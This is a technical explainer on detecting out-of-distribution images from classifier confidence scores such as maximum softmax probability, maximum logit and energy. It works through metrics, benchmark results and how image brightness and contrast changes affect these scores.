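# Out-of-distribution detection from classifier confidence and its sensitivity to image intensity

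## Logits, unfamiliar inputs and image intensity

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Given a picture of something not on the list, an ordinary classifier still returns one of its known classes, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed one of the simplest methods, which is to distrust an input when the classifier's confidence is low. The method needs no retraining and no second network, and researchers still compare newer detectors against it.

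A classifier's confidence depends on an image's brightness and contrast as well as its content. Darkening a photograph of a dog, or reducing its contrast, changes the classifier's outputs even though the dog is the same. A low score may therefore result from an unknown object or from a known object in poor light.

### From pixels to a score

One example is ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 25.6 million parameters. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the software resizes a photograph, crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales each pixel's red, green and blue values to between 0 (black) and 1 (the maximum). This gives 150,528 numbers. The software then subtracts a constant from each colour channel, divides by another, and passes the result to the network.

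Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, split such a network into an encoder and a linear head. The encoder is every layer except the last. It turns the pixel values into a vector h of features, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. The head stores a weight vector w and a constant c for each class k and computes

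z_k = w_k · h + c_k

The number z_k is the logit of class k. ResNet-50 produces 1,000 logits because ImageNet, the photo collection it was trained on, has 1,000 classes. The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, with only three classes and logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for horse, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

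A familiarity score is a function S(x) of the input that should be higher for images resembling the training data. The two scores considered here are the largest probability, or maximum softmax probability (0.867 in the example), and the largest logit, or maximum logit (5 in the example). Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use the standard rule of accepting an image as familiar if its score is above a threshold and flagging it otherwise. A threshold of 0.8 on the maximum softmax probability accepts the dog picture, and a threshold of 0.9 flags it. Raising the threshold flags more unfamiliar images but also more familiar ones.

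### What counts as unfamiliar

The training images X and their labels Y come from a joint distribution P(X, Y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when the test distribution equals the training distribution, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. This definition is so broad that either a new animal or a week of cloudy weather makes the data OOD.

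Distribution shifts are usually divided into semantic shift, where the input shows a class absent from training, and covariate shift, where the distribution of images P(X) changes but the relation of label to image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night, where differences in contrast and brightness cause covariate shift.

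The formal definition of semantic shift is less settled. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged. That can only be an idealisation, since adding images of a new class also changes P(X). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a shift in the labels brings a shift in the images. The formulation in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is easier to work with. An image depends on a semantic feature s and a covariate feature c, and its label depends on s alone. The paper's benchmark counts lighting changes as part of c, so dimming a picture of a dog changes c but not s.

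A single photograph has no distribution, so in practice whether it counts as OOD depends on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues describe a typical benchmark, which takes CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks) as ID and a dataset with no classes in common, such as the house numbers of SVHN, as OOD. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead count photographs of skin lesions as OOD if somebody has drawn on the skin in ink, even though the possible diagnoses are the same. They call their definition operational, arguing that an absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

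Many benchmarks change both the classes and the general look of the images. Wang and colleagues give the example of a common test in which an ImageNet classifier is run on Places, a collection of scenes. If the second dataset also happens to be darker or lower in contrast than the first, it is unclear which difference produced a good detection result.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen OOD image. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

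Suppose five ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The top three ID images each score higher than all four OOD images, the fourth scores higher than three, and the last scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 85%. For FPR95, the detector must accept at least 95% of the ID images, which with only five means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just under 0.60. Two of the four OOD images score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%.

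If the lowest ID score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, perhaps because that image was taken at dusk, AUROC drops to 80% and FPR95 rises to 75%. FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to the lowest-scoring familiar images, and in real results a detector can do much better on AUROC than on FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on CIFAR-10 against cropped photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. For a CIFAR-100 network (100 classes) tested on pure Gaussian noise, AUROC was 81.8% and FPR95 was 95.4%, no better at that threshold than accepting images at random.

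AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving all nine scores in the example leaves AUROC at 85% and FPR95 at 50%, because the evaluator sets a new threshold. A deployed detector keeps its old threshold, so if that were 0.59, halving the scores would make it flag all nine images, including the familiar ones. A change of light that lowers every score equally can therefore be quite damaging in deployment without changing the benchmark results.

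### Intensity as a map on pixel values

The simplest model of a global change of light replaces every pixel value x by

x′ = ax + b, with a > 0

Multiplying each pixel value x by a is intensity scaling, and adding b is an intensity offset. If the original image has mean μ and variance σ², the new mean is aμ + b. Each pixel's distance from the mean becomes (ax + b) − (aμ + b) = a(x − μ). The offset cancels, so the new variance is a²σ².

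A four-pixel image is enough to check this. The values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.05.

| Operation | a | b | Pixels | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Offset of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| All values halved | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
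| Contrast halved about the mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

The last two rows have the same variance, a quarter of the original. Darkening images by multiplication therefore also reduces their variance, so an experiment that does this cannot alone show whether the change in brightness or in variance affected the detector. The last row is a contrast change, which moves every pixel towards or away from the image's own mean μ, so b = (1 − a)μ varies from image to image.

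Software uses the words "brightness" and "contrast" inconsistently. In an OpenCV tutorial, Huamán writes the same linear map and notes that people sometimes say a controls contrast and b controls brightness. The *Adjustment* page in the documentation for Kornia, an image-processing library, lists two functions for each word. One brightness function adds the factor and the other multiplies by it. One contrast function also multiplies by the factor, the same operation as the second brightness function, and the other blends the image with its mean grey level. With a factor of 0.5, the first brightness function makes the image much brighter, turning the four pixels into 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 (values above 1 are cut off), while the second darkens it, turning them into 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

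PyTorch's *adjust_brightness* multiplies pixel values by a factor, so a factor of 0 gives a black image. Its *adjust_contrast* blends the image with its mean grey, so a factor of 0 gives a solid grey image. TensorFlow also adjusts contrast about the mean, but it computes a separate mean for each colour channel, which preserves an overall colour cast that blending with grey would weaken.

Below, darkening and dimming mean scaling intensity by a factor a < 1, and brightening means scaling it by a > 1. Contrast change means scaling pixel values about the image's own mean. Offset means an added constant, even where a paper's term is "brightness".

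The linear map no longer holds when it pushes pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, because software clips them. Multiplying the four pixels by 1.5 should give a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1125, but the brightest pixel would reach 1.2 and is clipped to 1, so the actual figures are 0.70 and 0.075. Clipping also destroys detail, as Huamán shows with clouds that turn solid white, and later rescaling cannot restore it. The map also doesn't cover gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power. Nightfall brings sensor noise, street lamps and new shadows as well as dimming the scene, so a controlled test that varies a and b isolates only one part of what changes in poor light.

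### What the network receives

The classifier never sees x itself. It sees the standardised value

u = (x − m)/s

where m and s are constants, one pair per colour channel, usually the mean and standard deviation over the whole training set. For ImageNet models PyTorch uses means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. It would be easy to assume that this step already removes differences in brightness. It does not, because m and s are the same for every image. A dark photograph is still dark after it.

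It does change what darkening amounts to. Scale the raw pixels by a, substitute x = su + m, and the new input is

u′ = (ax − m)/s = (a(su + m) − m)/s = au + (a − 1)m/s

Scaling the photograph's pixel values therefore both scales and shifts the network's input. In the red channel m/s is about 2.12, so halving the pixel values halves u and then subtracts 1.06, which is more than one standard deviation of the training data. The subtraction is 1.02 in green and 0.90 in blue, so the three channels shift by different amounts. A fully black image becomes about −2.12 in red, and a uniform image in the average colour of the training set becomes zero in every channel.

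A contrast change behaves differently. If the image's own mean is μ, the same substitution gives

u′ = au + (1 − a)(μ − m)/s

and the offset vanishes when the image is about as bright as the average training image. For the four pixels, read as red values with μ = 0.5, halving the contrast adds only 0.03. Lowering the contrast of a normally exposed photograph is thus close to a pure scaling of what the network receives, while dimming it is not. Any argument that starts from "multiply the input by a" has to say which input it means, the raw pixels or the standardised ones.

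Two questions remain about the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit. The first is whether a low value reflects missing content, such as the features of a known class, or merely a weak or shifted signal. The second is whether these scores should respond to brightness at all. Yang and colleagues observe that users generally expect an image classifier to cope with covariate shift, which suggests that it should still accept a darkened image of a dog as a dog. They also allow for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where the model should reject anything that departs from its training conditions. In those uses, the operator might want to be alerted to a change in exposure.

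## Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit as familiarity scores

For a classifier with K known classes and logits z_1, ..., z_K, the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is

MSP(x) = max_k [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

and the maximum logit, which some papers call MaxLogit or MLS, is

MaxLogit(x) = max_k z_k

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so both scores belong to the predicted class. The maximum logit is that class's logit alone, while MSP also depends on how it compares with the other K − 1 logits. MSP always lies between 1/K and 1.

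To turn either score into a detector, the operator sets a threshold λ using familiar images held out from training. With 1,000 such images, for example, the operator runs them through the network, sorts their scores, and sets λ to the 51st lowest, so that 950 of the images score λ or more. The detector then flags any new image that scores below λ. Using training images instead would set λ too high, because a network usually gives higher scores to images it has already fitted.

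A large part of this procedure's appeal is that it needs no unfamiliar images. However, the 95% figure covers only familiar images, so it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar ones will be accepted as familiar, and it holds only while new familiar images resemble the held-out ones. A threshold that suits the maximum logit of one network may also be useless for another, since logits have no common scale.

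### Adding a constant to every logit

Suppose all K logits rise by the same amount c. In the softmax, the factor exp(c) appears above and below the line and cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_k) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

MSP stays the same and the maximum logit rises by c. Dividing through by the largest exponential makes the reason plainer. If d_j is the gap between the largest logit and logit j, then

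MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j)), summing over the classes that did not win

Only the gaps matter to MSP. The maximum logit depends on the overall level of the logits as well.

If the constant c added to all of an image's logits were the same for every image, it would not affect the maximum logit as a detector, because the threshold could be shifted by the same amount. c matters when it varies from image to image, and whether that variation carries information about familiarity is an empirical question. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, so it does not depend on c either. The maximum logit therefore depends partly on a quantity that training determines only indirectly.

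### Two images on which the scores disagree

A classifier might have three classes: two similar dog breeds and trucks. A clear photograph of a dog that could be either breed gives logits of (10, 9, 0). A photograph of a mop, which looks faintly like the first breed, gives (3, −2, −2).

For the dog, the exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 1, so MSP is 22,026/30,130, or 0.73. For the mop, they are about 20.1, 0.14 and 0.14, so MSP is 0.99. The maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 3 for the mop. An MSP threshold of 0.8 rejects the dog and accepts the mop, while a maximum-logit threshold of 5 does the opposite. Adding 7 to each of the mop's logits gives (10, 5, 5), which raises its maximum logit to the same value as the dog's but leaves its MSP at 0.99.

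The dog has a low MSP because the network has strong evidence for two classes, and the softmax splits the probability between them. The mop has a high MSP because the network has weak evidence for one class and much less for the others. MSP measures how strongly the network prefers one known class over the rest, not how well the image fits any of them. The maximum logit is closer to a measure of fit in this example, but the logits alone are not enough to determine which score is right. If (3, −2, −2) came from a badly lit photograph of the first breed, the image should be accepted, as it would be using MSP but not the maximum logit.

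The problem grows with more classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out that large datasets such as ImageNet contain many classes that look alike, so a classifier can spread its probability over several of them even when the object is familiar and only its exact class is uncertain. Suppose a 1,000-class network, shown a familiar animal, gives five breeds a logit of 10 each and every other class 0. The MSP is just under 0.20, while an unfamiliar object with a single logit of 8 and 999 zeros gets 0.75.

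The number of classes also affects the MSP, even when no classes look alike. If the top logit is 5 and all the others are 0, the MSP is 0.94 with ten classes but 0.13 with a thousand, because the exponentials of the other 999 logits add up in the denominator. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit partly because it contains no such sum. It may still vary with the number of classes, since a network trained on more classes may well learn logits of a different size.

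### The early experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on networks that classified small images, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The unfamiliar inputs were images from other collections or random noise. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-100, it was 91% and 88%. The digit classifier reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against letters in printed typefaces.

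The digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91%, yet MSP separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits usually scored even higher. MSP therefore ranked the images quite well, even though its value was useless as a measure of confidence. The CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise than on scene photographs, with average MSPs of 77% and 56%.

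The same paper also used MSP to separate familiar images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. If familiar images that are hard to classify also have a low MSP, a detector that uses MSP to find unfamiliar images will reject them too.

In a paper published in 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues extended the comparison to larger problems. They tested pretrained ResNet-50 networks, using noise, computer-generated blobs, textures and scenes as the unfamiliar images. For the ImageNet network, average AUROC rose from 84.6% with MSP to 87.2% with the maximum logit (an appendix gives the MSP average as 85.2%). For a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Their FPR95 is not comparable with the one defined above because they treat unfamiliar images as the positive class.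 It is the share of familiar images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

The gain on Places365 is uneven. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% against the artificial blobs and from 65% to 79% against textures, but only from 61% to 64% against scenes from categories missing in training, which is the test nearest to the practical problem. The large average improvement therefore comes mostly from inputs that look nothing like scenes.

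A harder test used over 700,000 photographs of species absent from ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet with roughly 22,000 classes. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 54.6% to 63.2% on a ResNet-type network, and by about 8 points on two other designs. The paper's text says the maximum logit did better on every group of species, but its results for mammals show MSP slightly ahead on two of the three networks. For amphibians, both scores had AUROCs below 50% on the ResNet-type network (40.1% and 48.3%), so unfamiliar amphibians tended to be scored as more familiar than the familiar images.

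Two other experiments are relevant to the explanation from competing classes. In multi-label classification, a picture can have several correct labels, such as "person" and "bicycle", and the softmax makes them compete. MSP should therefore do badly there. Its AUROC was 74.2% on the PASCAL VOC dataset and 70.7% on COCO, compared with 90.9% and 90.3% for the maximum logit. The other experiment scored each pixel of a street scene separately. Where one object meets another, two classes compete and MSP drops, so the detector raises false alarms along outlines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can stay level there as the highest-scoring class changes. On real driving photographs, AUROC was 87.7% with MSP and 92.6% with the maximum logit.

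Another method, KL matching, keeps the softmax but compares all the class probabilities with a template for each class. The template records how the network typically spreads its probability for that class, so an image of a familiar dog need not look odd when the network splits its probability between two breeds. On ImageNet, KL matching reached 88.7% AUROC, above the maximum logit's 87.2%, and on Places365 the two were equal at 85.8%. Softmax probabilities don't depend on the overall logit level, so that level can't be essential to the improvement over MSP. Much of MSP's trouble on these datasets seems to come from keeping only the largest probability, and less from the softmax itself.

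### Raising the temperature

ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

S(x; T) = max_k [ exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T) ]

It also changes each pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the difference between them. With T = 1 and ε = 0, the method reduces to ordinary MSP.

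A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together and makes every image look less certain. It also changes how images rank against one another. Written with the gaps d_j, the score is S = 1/Σ exp(−d_j/T), where the winner now counts as a class with d = 0. For large T each exponential is close to 1 − d_j/T + d_j²/(2T²), so with N classes

S ≈ 1 / ( N − (1/T) Σ d_j + (1/(2T²)) Σ d_j² )

As T grows, the squared term shrinks faster than the one before it, and the ranking comes to depend on the sum of the gaps. Liang and colleagues call the average gap U₁:

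U₁ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (z_max − z_j), summing over the other classes

For the dog the gaps are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. For the mop they are 5 and 5, which average 5. The dog should therefore overtake the mop at some temperature:

| Temperature | Dog (10, 9, 0) | Mop (3, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.440 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.3454 | 0.3445 |
| 1,000 | 0.33455 | 0.33445 |

The order changes at a temperature of about 20. At T = 1, the dog's score depends mostly on the gap of 1 to the other breed, because exp(−1) is much larger than exp(−10). At high temperature, the gap of 10 to the truck class counts ten times as much as the gap to the other breed.

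U₁ is also, up to a constant factor, the largest logit minus the average of all the logits. If the average logit were the same for every image, MSP at a very high temperature would rank images as the maximum logit does. If the average varies, the two rankings can differ, because adding a constant to all the logits still leaves U₁ unchanged. Raising the temperature therefore removes much of MSP's sensitivity to another logit close to the largest, without making the score depend on the overall level of the logits.

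On the earlier CIFAR-10 test against cropped TinyImageNet photographs, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. With a different network on the same test, FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. The gain almost vanished when the unfamiliar images were closely related to the familiar ones. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar, AUROC rose only from 76.6% to 77.8%.

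Liang and colleagues obtained these results by choosing T and ε for each unfamiliar dataset using 1,000 images from that same dataset. They report in an appendix that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their comparison because of this tuning, arguing that a detector should not be tuned on the kind of anomaly it will have to detect. Later results, discussed below, give their argument some support.

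### The energy score

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps all the logits without turning them into probabilities. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, write it as

E(x) = T log Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is usually 1. The largest exponential dominates the sum, so the energy behaves like a softened maximum. It is at least the maximum logit and at most log K above it. The energy is 10.31 for the dog and 3.01 for the mop, so it ranks them in the same order as the maximum logit does. Like the maximum logit, it rises by c when every logit rises by c.

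Taking the logarithm of MSP connects all three scores:

log MSP = MaxLogit − E (with T = 1)

For the dog, this is 10 − 10.31 = −0.31, the logarithm of 0.73. Shijo and colleagues interpret the relation as a difference in the sign of each score's response to the other classes' logits. With the top logit fixed, raising the other logits raises the energy, lowers MSP, and leaves the maximum logit unchanged. The best score for a given network should then depend on whether familiar or unfamiliar images have the higher runner-up logits. A dog that looks like a cross between two breeds has a high runner-up logit, but an unfamiliar object that slightly resembles several things might have one too.

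### The scores on current networks

Shijo and colleagues compared the scores on six ready-trained ImageNet networks against six unfamiliar datasets. ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local filters. ViT, Swin and Eva are transformers, which process it as a set of patches. Each cell gives the average AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent:

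| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ATLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.7 / 77.8 | 74.8 / 80.3 | 73.9 / 86.1 | 78.7 / 71.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6 / 75.0 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.6 / 64.3 | 84.1 / 65.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9 / 56.8 | 79.1 / 55.9 | 76.0 / 63.7 | 87.1 / 44.3 |
| ViT | 85.9 / 45.2 | 83.2 / 39.9 | 81.4 / 40.9 | 90.6 / 32.3 |
| Swin | 83.7 / 54.2 | 83.6 / 47.9 | 82.2 / 48.7 | 88.3 / 44.0 |
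| Eva | 88.0 / 40.9 | 87.6 / 36.6 | 86.9 / 34.8 | 92.3 / 29.4 |

If the argument from similar classes is right, the maximum logit should beat MSP on both metrics for all six networks, since each has 1,000 classes. It has the better FPR95 on five of the six, but MSP has the better AUROC on five, by margins from negligible (Swin) to nearly 3 points (EfficientNetV2). Perhaps the maximum logit better identifies the familiar images with the very lowest MSP, such as dogs of ambiguous breed. FPR95 depends heavily on those images, whereas AUROC averages over all familiar images. Shijo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not fit ResNet-50d, where MSP wins on both metrics.

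The last column shows their own method, Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration (ATLI). They sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and measured how well the logit in each position, taken alone, separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Some positions far down the list worked about as well as the top one. These positions varied between networks, as did whether familiar images had higher or lower values there.

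ATLI therefore adds the average of selected other logits, each with a plus or minus sign, to the top logit. It first standardises every position by its mean and standard deviation on the training data. To choose positions and signs without real unfamiliar images, it generates artificial examples. Half are equal blends of two training photographs from different classes, and half are random feature vectors that lie far from the training features. With 100 of the 1,000 logits selected, average FPR95 fell from 54.5% for the maximum logit to 47.8%, and average AUROC rose from 81.9% to 86.9%. The method remained stable with only 1,000 training images for choosing the settings.

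In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones, while the mean over all classes is often similar for both. Their score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the rest. In its basic form, it is the same as ODIN's U₁, the limit that MSP approaches at high temperature. They offer a proof that LogitGap's false positive rate is no worse than MSP's when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998, and above it the two scores rank images in nearly the same way. The theorem does not cover MSP at its usual temperature of 1.

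The practical novelty is to average the gaps over only the N largest logits, on the grounds that the many classes unrelated to an image mostly add noise. The choice of N can reverse a ranking. With all three classes, the dog scores 5.5 and the mop 5, but with N = 2 the dog scores 1 and the mop still scores 5. A small N therefore penalizes images with close rival classes, as MSP does. Liang, Hou and colleagues got good results with N between 20% and 50% of the number of classes. They also describe how to choose N using at most 100 familiar images and some artificial unfamiliar ones.

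They tested the scores in two quite different settings. One was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with six unfamiliar datasets. The other was CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, which can act as a classifier if the class names serve as the text. CLIP used the ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar images came from three collections, among them ImageNet-OOD. For CLIP, the MSP column is the equivalent score that the CLIP literature calls maximum concept matching. The metrics are again AUROC and FPR95:

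| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 77.2 / 78.8 |
| Maximum logit | 89.9 / 48.2 | 77.0 / 77.5 |
| Energy | 90.0 / 48.3 | 74.8 / 81.6 |
| LogitGap | 90.6 / 34.9 | 79.2 / 75.2 |

With ten classes, the maximum logit lets through many more unfamiliar images than MSP does at the 95% threshold, although their AUROC is almost the same. When CIFAR-100 supplied the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 53.1% for MSP and 66.6% for the maximum logit. This roughly fits the argument from similar classes. Ten mostly distinct classes seldom split the probability of a familiar image, so a strong runner-up more often means that the image is unfamiliar, and the maximum logit loses this information by ignoring runners-up. In the CLIP test, the two scores are nearly tied.

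ODIN did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, with an AUROC of 86.3% and an FPR95 of 63.8%. Its published advantage evidently depended on the networks, the unfamiliar datasets, the tuning, or perhaps all three. The figures for ATLI and LogitGap deserve similar caution because they come from the methods' developers.

### Choosing between them

Larger comparisons suggest that no ranking of the scores will hold for every network. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a 2026 conference paper, tests 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. The choice of detector alone accounts for 7% of the variance in AUROC, the particular pairing of detector and network for 21%, and the kind of unfamiliar image for 34%. Upgrading a classifier may also make its detector much worse. One modern training recipe raised classification accuracy from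 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered AUROC, averaged over all the detectors, from 89.1% to 74.3%.

The same study separated the familiar images that each network classified correctly from those it got wrong. MSP was much worse at distinguishing the misclassified images from unfamiliar ones, because the misclassified images were hard and so already had low scores. Detectors that use the network's internal features in other ways showed almost no such drop. But for networks trained on blended images, with methods called MixUp and CutMix, detection was about equally good on both groups.

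In a February 2026 comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested separately how well scores detect ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar images. They used a small convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned transformer, and ranked the scores by measures that combine a classifier's error rate with the share of images it accepts. MSP and related probability scores were among the best at detecting ordinary mistakes on both networks. On the convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. As the images became less similar, methods based on distances between feature vectors did best. On the transformer, methods based on gradients or on reconstructing the features detected unfamiliar images better than MSP or the maximum logit.

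Their finding for similar images seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results of Liang, Hou and colleagues, where MSP had a much better FPR95. The studies used different networks and metrics, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed misclassified familiar images before testing for unfamiliar ones. Removing those images should help MSP, so the disagreement more likely comes from the different networks and metrics.

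The case for the maximum logit is strongest when several known classes can fit an image equally well. It is clearest in multi-label classification, where softmax wrongly treats the labels as mutually exclusive, and fairly good at object boundaries and in classifiers with many near-identical classes. MSP is better for catching the classifier's own mistakes. It can also work better on unfamiliar images when the known classes are few and distinct, or when the network tends to give unfamiliar objects high logits for classes besides the top one. For a standard 1,000-class network, the evidence is too mixed to pick a score in advance. Both scores come from a single pass through the network, so it makes sense to compare them on held-out familiar images and on unfamiliar ones like those the system will probably encounter, and to repeat the comparison whenever the network changes.

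## Why unfamiliar images tend to get lower logits

Ordinary training contains no unfamiliar images, so nothing in it directly teaches a network to give them low logits. Both scores still detect them better than chance on most benchmarks. The usual explanations start from the geometry of the last layer. If we leave out the constant c_k, the logit of class k is

z_k = w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

Here ‖w_k‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the image's feature vector (its feature norm), and θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The weights don't change after training, so an image gets a low logit only if its feature norm or cos θ_k is small.

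Suppose a classifier of dogs and cats has three features, which respond to fur, a long muzzle and slit pupils. Its weight vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for dog and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for cat, both of length 1.

| Image | Features | Feature norm | Largest cosine | Dog logit | Cat logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | (6, 8, 0) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.998 |
| Slipper | (1.5, 2, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
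| Crocodile | (0, 6, 8) | 10 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 0.83 |

The slipper activates the dog features in the usual proportions but only a quarter as strongly, so its logits are low because its feature vector has a small norm. The crocodile's features are as strong as the dog's, but a long muzzle with slit pupils and no fur fits neither class, so its logits are low because of the angle between its feature vector and the class weights. Each image's two logits differ by 1.6, which gives both images an MSP of 0.83, but the maximum logit is 2.5 for the slipper and 6.4 for the crocodile.

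### Evenly spread classes and filtering

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to explain why MSP works at all. Nothing in a softmax layer itself makes it less confident far from the training data, and in simple two-dimensional examples its confidence even grows with distance. Yet published AUROCs for softmax confidence range from 75% to 99%. Pearce et al. attribute this performance to two properties that ordinary training tends to produce.

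One factor is how the weight vectors are arranged. Under simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues prove that a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread, so that the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1) for K classes. With two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with a thousand they are nearly at right angles. The trained networks they measured came reasonably close to this, although related classes such as dog breeds had weight vectors somewhat nearer each other. MSP flags an image only if its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of most familiar images, and even spacing enlarges the region where this happens.

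They tested this with LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on three of the ten MNIST digits. They froze the last layer's weights in various arrangements, trained the other layers, and used Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% for every arrangement, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. Telling three digits from clothing is an easy problem, but the result shows that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar images because of their last layer.

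The other property is filtering. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its pattern, and training favours patterns that help separate the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, which makes the feature norm small. When it contains some, they seldom occur in a familiar combination, which makes the largest cosine small. Pearce and colleagues found both tendencies in ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets.

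They also tried to test the filter on every kind of input. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images, and ran 2²⁷ random ones (about 134 million) through a network. The images with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but had recognisable traces of that digit. This is good evidence about noise but little evidence about real objects, because randomly sampled pixels almost never form a picture of one.

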